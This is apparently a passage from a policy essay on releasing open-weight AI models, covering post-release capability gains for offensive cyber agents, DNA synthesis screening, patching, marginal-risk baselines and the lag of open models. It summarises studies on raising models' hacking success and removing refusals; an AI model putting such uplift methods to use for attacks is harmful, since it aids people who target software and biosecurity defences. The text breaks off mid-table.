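An attacker can also let a model think for longer or try again after it fails. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much this could improve the hacking skills of another Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They tested it on 36 exercises from a competition for high school students, and it solved 58% in a single attempt.

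The researchers tried giving the model repeated attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, and having it rewrite its instructions after a failure. They also fine-tuned it on 33 of its own successful attempts and had it redesign its scaffold. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40%, to over 80%, with eight hours of computing on one H100. This cost less than $36, which almost anyone who can run an open model could afford, and required neither a stronger model nor an expert.

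Hacking suits this approach because attackers can usually tell at once whether they have succeeded, although a live system may not let them keep trying. The gains also shrank as the researchers added attempts and steps, partly because the model often repeated the same command without making progress.

Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar limit. When their model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 56.7%, but the gains levelled off after about six extensions.

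The gains from extra computation also overlap with the gains from better training. According to *Thomson* (2026), running a newer open model, Qwen3.5-397B, with four times the usual computation per question raised its average score by 6.1 points. Further training raised it by 6.8 points with the usual computation. Doing both raised it by 8.8 points, so an assessor who measured the two gains separately and added them would overestimate the total at 12.9.

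Letting a model think for longer seems to be a poor substitute for facts it lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking was not yet effective for tasks that depend on knowledge. If a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data, an attacker probably could not recover that knowledge by running the model for longer.

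### Cheaper hardware

Attackers need less hardware when someone makes a model smaller or faster. Nvidia's compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B responds 1.71 times as fast as the original and fits on one server with eight H100s. DeepSeek's R1, by comparison, needs eight of the more expensive H200s. Nvidia also compressed a Llama model from 70 billion parameters to 49 billion. The smaller model ran on one H100 and processed at least 2.17 times as much text as the original did at its most efficient setting.

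A small group would struggle to repeat the compression, but it could download the finished model and rent a server. Eight H100s cost about $36 an hour at the cloud price Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used. Someone who wants help with a single plan could afford that, but running thousands of copies at once would still be expensive. Lower chip prices would make both uses cheaper, along with fine-tuning.

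### Illustration: a $360,000 adaptation

Suppose an adaptation costs $360,000 in computing on the day a developer publishes a model, and the computation it requires falls sixfold each year. If chip prices stay the same, the adaptation will cost $60,000 after one year and $10,000 after two. After about 13 months, it will cost less than $50,000. Nearly all the terrorist plots in the research Zhang cites cost less than that amount.

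The starting price is realistic for a large project. Nvidia's reinforcement learning run would have cost $280,000 at $2 an hour, or about $630,000 at the cloud price above. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025). The paper places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It then uses families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training computation, and attributes the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

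The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction in cost to a fiftyfold reduction each year. After two years, the adaptation in the illustration would cost between $144 and $360,000.

The sixfold figure also may not carry over to fine-tuning. It describes the computation needed to train a new model to a given level, so it includes improvements in the main training that cannot help a model already trained. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, though Nvidia and Muennighoff's team made much of their progress that way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run, so an improvement that saves a lot of computation in a large run might save little in a small one.

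*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that improvements made after the main training are worth roughly a threefold increase in training computation each year, on top of bigger training runs and better algorithms. But nearly all the techniques behind that figure date from 2022 and 2023. The figure also measures how much the best models improve, not how much cheaper it becomes to adapt an old one.

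### Judging a release by training compute and predictive loss

Some people conclude from cases like Llama 3.1 405B that a developer should not judge a release by what testers can get the model to do, because better methods will arrive after the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. They argue that training computation and predictive loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, are better guides to what future methods could get it to do, since neither changes once the model is published. If a hosted model later becomes dangerous, people could probably make an open model with similar training computation and loss just as dangerous.

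Several results support this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites the success of training on 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the model. Larger models, which take more computation to train, also tend to gain more from later techniques. The telecoms scaffold raised Llama 3.1 405B's success rate by 40 percentage points, but the 70B version's by only 25.

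Muennighoff and colleagues used a much smaller Qwen model, so they did not test the strongest version of the argument, that anyone could have converted Llama 3.1 405B with those 1,000 examples. Nvidia's conversion took millions of examples and a great deal of further training, so some of LN-Ultra's ability came from new data rather than the original weights.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested more directly whether the gains are predictable, comparing 18 further training runs starting from two small models on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems, which suggests that the original weights largely determine what training can bring out. But measurements available before training, including the probability the model gave to a correct solution, explained only 30% of the predictable variation in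 gains for one model and 24% for the other. Results from another fine-tuned version predicted the gains better, which is a reason to fine-tune a model and test the result before releasing it.

Compute and loss can also fail to reveal a gap in a model's knowledge of one subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the dangerous biology knowledge but matched the unfiltered ones in size and general abilities. Both kinds would fall in the same category under a threshold based on compute and average loss, so the developer would get no credit for filtering.

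A fixed limit on compute would go out of date as well. If the sixfold rate held for two years, a developer could match a model at Meta's limit of 10^26 operations with only about 3 × 10^24. A limit on loss avoids this problem because better algorithms also lower loss.

Training compute and loss are more useful for choosing which models need a large allowance for later progress than for deciding whether to release one. If a model has high training compute and low loss but scores poorly on dangerous tasks, an assessor should suspect that the tests have missed something.

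### Why attackers may abandon an old model

Even if people keep improving an old model, newer ones may surpass it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An attacker who can download a better model has little reason to spend $10,000 adapting an old one, so the old release adds little to the danger.

Defenders may also get some warning. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that developers of the closed models could use that time to warn people and prepare. The essay makes this argument about AI takeover, and finds deliberate misuse by people more troubling.

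Attackers will not always switch to newer models, however, because an older one may be good enough for their plans. The developer of a newer model may have filtered its training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or may offer it only as a hosted service. If developers become more cautious, an older release trained on unfiltered data could remain attractive to attackers for years. Some attackers will also not need to do their own fine-tuning, since Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models already fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

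### How far ahead an assessor could look

An assessor could defend looking two years ahead. Nvidia converted Llama 3.1 405B within nine months of its release, so looking only six months ahead would have missed the largest known improvement to that model. Much beyond two years, cost forecasts become too wide to be useful, and many attackers will probably have switched to newer models. The assessor should look further ahead if the model is likely to remain the most capable one without a filter.

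Falling costs are the easiest change to allow for. If fine-tuning costs fell sixfold a year, testers could simulate an attacker with $50,000 two years from now by spending 36 times as much today, or $1.8 million. By that measure, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss may have allowed for about two years of falling costs. Testers should also keep adding attempts and steps until the scores stop rising, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, part of the safety margin will be used up by methods that attackers already have.

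Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder to allow for. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 units of capability a year when training computation stays the same, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Two years of progress at 0.3 units a year would slightly exceed the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An assessor could therefore check whether the model would stay below the threshold after improving by that much by testing a hosted model that is already that much stronger. This estimate may overstate how much people can improve existing weights in general, but judging by Llama's AIME scores, it could understate the gain in a single field.

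The allowance should therefore depend on the threat. It should be large for hacking, where attackers can check results automatically and train the model on its successes. It could be smaller for a biological threat that depends on scarce knowledge, if no available teacher or dataset could supply that knowledge. Davidson and colleagues suggest making this allowance by lowering the pass mark on dangerous tasks. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

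Such an allowance would delay useful releases. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year, a frontier developer that set aside 0.6 units would have to stop publishing weights about 13 months earlier than one that set aside nothing. People who prefer to count present barriers could fairly object that researchers and firms would lose a year of better open models to guard against methods that may never appear. This objection is strongest where past improvements have been small and the model is far from the threshold.

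Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training data, later training methods, tools or form of release. A developer could also retest a published model when someone else releases a better training recipe or a much stronger teacher model. It could then use the results to warn defenders and set a more accurate allowance for its next release.

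## How obstacles outside the model rise and fall

A developer controls few of the obstacles outside its model, and these can strengthen or weaken after release. DNA suppliers may start checking their customers, or new equipment may make laboratory work easier. Software owners may fix the flaws an attacker hoped to use, or leave them unfixed for years. Barriers change differently in biology and cybersecurity because an attacker in biology has to do physical work with materials from suppliers, while an attacker in cybersecurity mainly needs a target with an unfixed flaw.

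### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests, such as those OpenAI gave gpt-oss, measure whether a model correctly answers questions about laboratory work. They do not show whether a beginner could do that work with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question, run from June to August 2025.

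The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only ordinary internet sources. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so in that respect they resembled downloaded copies.

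Participants attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant.

More than nine in ten participants failed, even though the researchers had provided the laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would also have to obtain both and join the separate steps into one project. If a developer's threat model in mid-2025 was a lone novice with a couple of months, the developer had good reason to count practical skill as a present barrier. Nine beginners did complete all three core tasks within eight weeks, so the barrier was not absolute.

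### What the null result leaves open

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times.

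Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and significant. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models may well have improved a novice's chances, though probably not dramatically.

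The trial is a much weaker guide to later models. The 2025 models often recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors in related work. People may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A system that could watch someone work and correct their mistakes might help far more than one that answers typed questions. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

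For an open-weight release, the trial is most useful as a baseline. If researchers repeated it every year with the best downloadable model, after removing its refusals, developers could see whether the skill barrier was falling and how quickly, which they cannot learn from a single 2025 result.

### Automated and remote laboratories

Automation could weaken the skill barrier even if novices gained no skill. Someone who could not carry out a procedure might instruct a robot or pay a remote laboratory to do it. Hong and colleagues did not test this, and caution that their estimate may not hold once people connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) similarly argue that automated laboratories and AI agents compound the risks from AI in biology.

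A remote laboratory could also add a barrier, because its operator can check customers and refuse suspicious work. That protects people only if other laboratories that can do the work make similar checks. The screening policy that the US government adopted in November 2026 governs what federally funded researchers buy, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. A developer that counts practical skill as a lasting barrier would need evidence about what these laboratories can do for an untrained customer and which customers they refuse.

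### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. The company can check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A downloaded model cannot supply the physical material, so its user may still have to pass these checks.

US suppliers screened voluntarily for many years. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening framework. Mehta and Hopkins explain that the framework's standing became doubtful when the Trump administration withdrew the executive order behind it. A new order in May 2025 called for a replacement, and the White House published one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone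 else?*

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

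The biggest change may be in who checks the suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government had relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, but NIST will now set standards and verify the screening systems. NIST will also test suppliers by simulating attacks. Developers could use those results as evidence of how well screening works, instead of assuming that a supplier with a screening policy catches dangerous orders.

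The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it will still leave large gaps then. Suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration can revise the policy. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back old machines but does not require it. Gronvall also sees screening as only one of many defences, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

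Rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled. China and India have no national screening policies, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to an industry consortium that screens orders. The European Union has proposed a law that would replace "divergent or absent national rules" with mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

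US rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US screening requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The November policy probably achieves less than that, because a supplier can ignore it if none of its customers have federal funding. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, no binding global standard requires all suppliers to screen orders the same way, so scrutiny can depend more on where someone places an order than on how dangerous the order is.

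### Whether screening can keep up

AI can help people design sequences that do not resemble the known threats on a screening list. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. If so, screening that works well when a developer publishes a model could offer much less protection a few years later.

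Suppliers can update their screening software too. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools whose makers had recently improved them to recognise AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins. Two already performed better than the US framework required, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers new approaches urgent because AI design will keep improving. The tests show that screening need not become less effective if somebody keeps paying for updates and suppliers install them.

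AI may help with that work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threats it creates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), however, concludes that governments lack the enforcement capacity to keep pace with rapidly falling technical barriers. Better screening software would be of limited use if nobody required the remaining suppliers to adopt it.

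### How patching affects a fixed model

In cybersecurity, a model can become less harmful after release even if nobody changes it. It can find a certain set of flaws in a given version of a program, so if defenders run it first and maintainers fix those flaws, an attacker who runs it later will find far fewer.

Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program. Before the weights are released, defenders find all the flaws, maintainers fix 900, and four in five owners install the fixes. Someone who then downloads the weights can find 100 usable flaws on the updated machines and all 1,000 on the others. Those 100 still matter because an attacker may need only one. If maintainers fixed them too, the same model would find no usable flaws on updated machines, but the one in five machines without the fixes would still have all 1,000.

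New versions of a program bring new flaws. Its maintainers can run the model on new code before they distribute it, so in well-maintained software these flaws need not favour attackers. But attackers may connect a downloaded model to better tools and find flaws that the maintainers missed. The maintainers would have to keep testing with equally good tools.

Some systems never receive fixes. The manufacturer of an old router or medical device may have stopped issuing updates, and the owner of an industrial machine may be unwilling to interrupt production to install them. A published fix can increase the danger to these systems, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a model that helps defenders find and fix flaws could also speed up attacks on many unpatched systems.

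A developer that wants to count patching as a barrier therefore needs to know which systems an attacker in its threat model would target. Patches may give good protection to a bank that updates within days, but almost none to a water company that runs software its supplier no longer supports. If the catastrophe involves essential services, the average protection across all computers could be badly misleading.

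### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of giving defenders early access. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human guidance.

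Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, appeared in August, so the defenders had about four months before another developer had a comparable model. Z.ai gave them two more weeks by delaying publication of the weights.

How much safer this head start made people depends on how many of the flaws defenders found were then fixed. For each flaw, a maintainer had to confirm it, write a fix and distribute it, and the owners of affected machines had to install it. Volunteer maintainers may not be able to handle more than 10,000 flaws in a few months. The number of flaws found shows that early access was useful to defenders, but a developer deciding whether to publish similar weights would need to know how many remain unfixed on important systems.

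A programme for trusted defenders also leaves many defenders out. Microsoft (2026), Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and other signatories of an open letter supporting open weights argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. This argument is strong for maintainers of small projects and for firms that no AI company would think to invite. But many of them could use a monitored hosted model, and defenders lose their head start if attackers get the weights on the same day.

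### Testing the case for delay

Thinking Machines Lab bases its approach to open weights on this kind of preparation. It asks whether the ecosystem around a model is ready, as well as whether the model is safe. By readiness it means several layers of defence, in which organisations patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers develop ways for AI models to strengthen defences at scale.

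The lab recognises that defenders need capable models to build these defences, but that each time access widens, more people have a chance to misuse the models. It therefore proposes widening access in stages and vetting defenders along the way. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too dangerous to publish today could become "less risky as the ecosystem changes", and the developer might then release its weights.

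That can happen only if other people use the delay to do specific things, some of which would take years.

| Defence | Who has to act | Likely timing | If they do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for flaws found through early access | Software maintainers, then system owners | Before attackers can download a similar model, perhaps four to six months | Attackers can exploit the flaws that remain |
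| Screening for US buyers with federal funding | NIST, suppliers and research institutions | October 2027 | Protection depends on what suppliers choose to do |
| Screening for all US orders | Congress, the Commerce Department and NIST | Early 2028, if Congress passes a law early in 2027 and the rules take a year | Buyers without federal funding stay outside the rules |
| Screening in the EU | EU legislators and member states | Adoption expected in 2027, with enforcement to follow | National rules stay uneven |
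| Screening by most suppliers | Governments, suppliers and equipment makers | A target of 2030 | Some suppliers continue to fill orders without checks |

The 2028 date follows from NTI's proposal for Congress to reconcile two existing bills and require binding rules within one year. The 2030 target comes from *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a strategy from Sentinel Bio, which was one of the funders of Hong and colleagues' trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by then, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry barely met the first target, almost one in five suppliers might not fully screen their orders and customers.

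The case for delay is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity. Four months is enough to fix many serious flaws in well-maintained software, and defenders can measure their progress. In biology, a developer that held back a model in December 2026 would wait ten months for the US policy to take full effect, and longer for rules that cover private buyers. A short delay could still help if suppliers used it to update their screening software, but it would not give lawmakers enough time to act.

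*Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to doubt that governments will use the time to prepare. It argues that political systems resist preparing for a threat and then react strongly after the first disaster. The essay considers this tolerable for hacking, because governments would respond to a few expensive attacks long before the internet collapsed. It extends the argument to bioterrorism, reasoning that most past attempts killed nobody and that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. On this view, a small attack would provoke a ban before the worst ones became possible.

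The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack also could not recover weights already on private machines, so the argument is stronger for hosted models.

DNA screening provides mixed evidence on the essay's view of politics. The US government acted before any major AI-enabled biological attack. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, and they partly credit the COVID-19 pandemic for the increased attention. Still, the resulting policy was more than a year late and covered only part of the market. Governments can prepare, but a developer should expect them to do so slowly.

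Several groups could also leave the work to each other. A developer may publish weights because it expects suppliers to screen, while suppliers wait for Congress and Congress assumes that developers have made their models safe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack that uses AI. A plan for delay that names no responsible person and no date would make it more likely that each group relies on the others to act.

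Delaying a model's release does not make it safer if nobody uses the time to improve patching or screening. Barriers outside the model may even weaken during the delay, as laboratory automation improves or older software loses support. Delay also withholds the weights from defenders who could have used them to find flaws or study attacks. A developer that cites ecosystem readiness as its reason for delay should therefore check, when the delay ends, whether the defences it was waiting for exist.

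### When a developer could count an outside barrier

An outside barrier should be in force before a developer relies on it for an open-weight release. In December 2026, that rules out the full US screening policy and the EU's proposed law. The developer could still count the screening that suppliers already do, at the strength that realistic tests support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), so their companies could not reasonably count it as an existing barrier.

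The barrier also takes money and people to maintain. Screening software needs updates as AI design tools improve, and somebody has to test whether suppliers use it properly. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science*, as 王 reports, that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with no certainty of funding. If the budget for the next few years is uncertain, a developer should rely less on the barrier in those years, even if it works well on release day.

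How easily someone could bypass a barrier depends on the attacker in the threat model. A supplier that screens its customers offers little protection against someone who can buy from one that doesn't, and a patch doesn't protect machines whose owners never install it. The developer should look at the weakest route that its assumed attacker could realistically find, because average coverage is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can choose among routes.

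Developers should not count barriers that they only hope will exist. A company that gives defenders early access to a model should count the fixes that owners have installed, not those it expects, preferably as measured by someone with no interest in the release. It should also discount any barrier that the model itself weakens. For example, a lack of practical skill in biology hinders beginners without any law or funding, but a model that coaches them through laboratory work is designed to make up for that lack. Researchers would have to test beginners while they use the model to find out how much of the barrier remains.

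These conditions would be too strict if they stopped developers from planning around improvements that are well under way. A developer that expects better US screening could set a provisional release date after October 2027. It could then publish the weights if NIST had verified the screening systems, suppliers had passed its tests, and the buyers in the threat model could not easily buy from other suppliers. If the work was behind schedule, the developer could postpone the release.

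## Comparing a release with what others have released or will release

Another developer can also remove a barrier to misuse by publishing a model that helps attackers overcome it. After that, a developer may protect people very little by withholding its own weights. Many release decisions therefore depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools.

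### The origin of marginal risk

Bommasani, Kapoor and others stated the idea early on in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a six-step assessment modelled on how computer security experts analyse threats.

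Assessors first describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They then describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Next, they look for evidence of what open weights add to that risk. Finally, they consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. Four, on phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study, for example, found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people could already find that information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that they were flawed.

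Kapoor and colleagues allow assessors to measure marginal risk against hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. They also ask assessors to anticipate how defences will change in response to a new risk. Assessors can therefore use their method to count either the barriers that exist now or those that will remain, depending on the baseline.

### Three baselines

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year without AI and 3 in 1,000 with the models people can already download, and that it would rise to 4 in 1,000 if a developer published a new model. Suppose also that another developer will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, whatever the first developer does.

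| Baseline | Added risk in this example |
|---|---|
| No AI | 3 in 1,000 a year, from the new model and earlier ones together |
| Models available today | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Models likely to be available soon without this release | 1 in 1,000 a year for six months, or 1 in 2,000 in total |

The no-AI baseline stays the same as models improve, so it is useful for tracking how much AI has increased a danger. It is less useful for judging one release, because the measured increase includes help that attackers could get from older models. OpenAI's biology threshold, which compares a model with the tools of 2021, works in much the same way.

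Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with models that were already available, and DeepSeek's tiers also start from existing models. The result depends on which models the developer counts as available. CAISI, a testing centre within NIST, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Its release therefore added something new compared with other open models, but much less against a baseline that included closed ones.

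A closed model is a substitute only for attackers who can use it for the same purpose. If its safeguards stop them, its greater capability does not help them. This is why Fasano and colleagues could conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, even though Anthropic already had a similar model. An open-weight developer should normally compare its model with others that attackers can download, and count a hosted model only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards.

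The third baseline is a forecast, just like a claim about cheaper fine-tuning or better DNA screening, so a developer that counts future dangers must also count future substitutes to be consistent. For example, if it rejects a release because fine-tuning will be cheaper in 2028, it must also consider the better models that attackers will be able to download by then. If the new model will soon be one of several that give attackers the same help, withholding it only delays the danger.

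A forecast of a substitute needs as much support as a forecast about any other barrier, and it can easily be wrong. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but the best open model was then still about three months behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The developer also has to predict whether the substitute will have the dangerous skill. In Moonshot's own test, its filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at exploiting software flaws than an existing DeepSeek model.

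A release can also speed up the development of models that could substitute for it. Nvidia used DeepSeek R1's outputs to train LN-Ultra, so R1 helped produce one of the open models that soon matched it. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, neither can claim that the danger would have arrived anyway. Evidence that a rival has already set a release date supports that claim much more strongly than a general belief that somebody will publish something similar.

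### How far open models are behind

Raschka measured how far open models trailed closed ones by taking an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and finding the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

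The gap grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap at release varied widely for earlier models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek R1 was 130.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

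Epoch AI made that comparison before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on three simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with a closed one from June, five months before the open weights appeared. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, and in December it concluded that the gap had broadly held.

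How far open models lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. A developer worried about one dangerous skill should measure that skill, because an average over many tests could hide a much larger or smaller gap.

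### What the gap means for a release at the frontier

If a developer's best model is closed, the gap roughly shows how long people would otherwise wait to download a similar one. By these measures, publishing the weights of a leading model in December 2026 would give people its general abilities about three months early and its hacking abilities perhaps five to seven months early. In the example above, the release would add risk only during that period.

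The distance to Anthropic's best model is of little use to Moonshot or Z.ai, which already publish some of the most capable open models. Moonshot needs to know how soon another developer will publish an equally capable model, which that distance does not measure. On 3 December, a month after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, no other open model in Raschka's comparison had matched it.

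The gap also reflects past decisions to publish weights. If the few developers at the open frontier began to withhold their best models, people would wait longer for a substitute than the recent record suggests. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the wait for an open version would be longer when measured from the time a company first had the capability.

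Not everyone can use a model on the day its weights are released. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so many small organisations can't run it unless they rent a server or find a smaller version. Commey (2026) therefore argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that release dates are a poor measure of how long each group has to wait for a model it can use.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

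Commey's mathematical model divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal an AI model, copy its abilities from a hosted version, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders with few resources, such as volunteer software maintainers, often lack these options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

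Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

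If the developer publishes the weights, every group gets the model immediately. In year t, a group's expected capability is q × e^(−λt) higher than it would have been without the release, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. If the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, publishing it adds more to the defenders' capability, because at these rates they would have waited longer for a substitute. Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

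Publishing may still be the worse choice. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from it, because they had almost no chance of finding a substitute. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publishing it still adds more for adversaries than for defenders after a year (0.68 against 0.61).

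Commey then compares four policies by their total effect on society, which is the benefits minus both the harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, first within a reference range and then within a wider one.

| Policy | Result with the illustrative inputs | Share of reference cases where it is best | Share of wider cases where it is best |
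|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or vetted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
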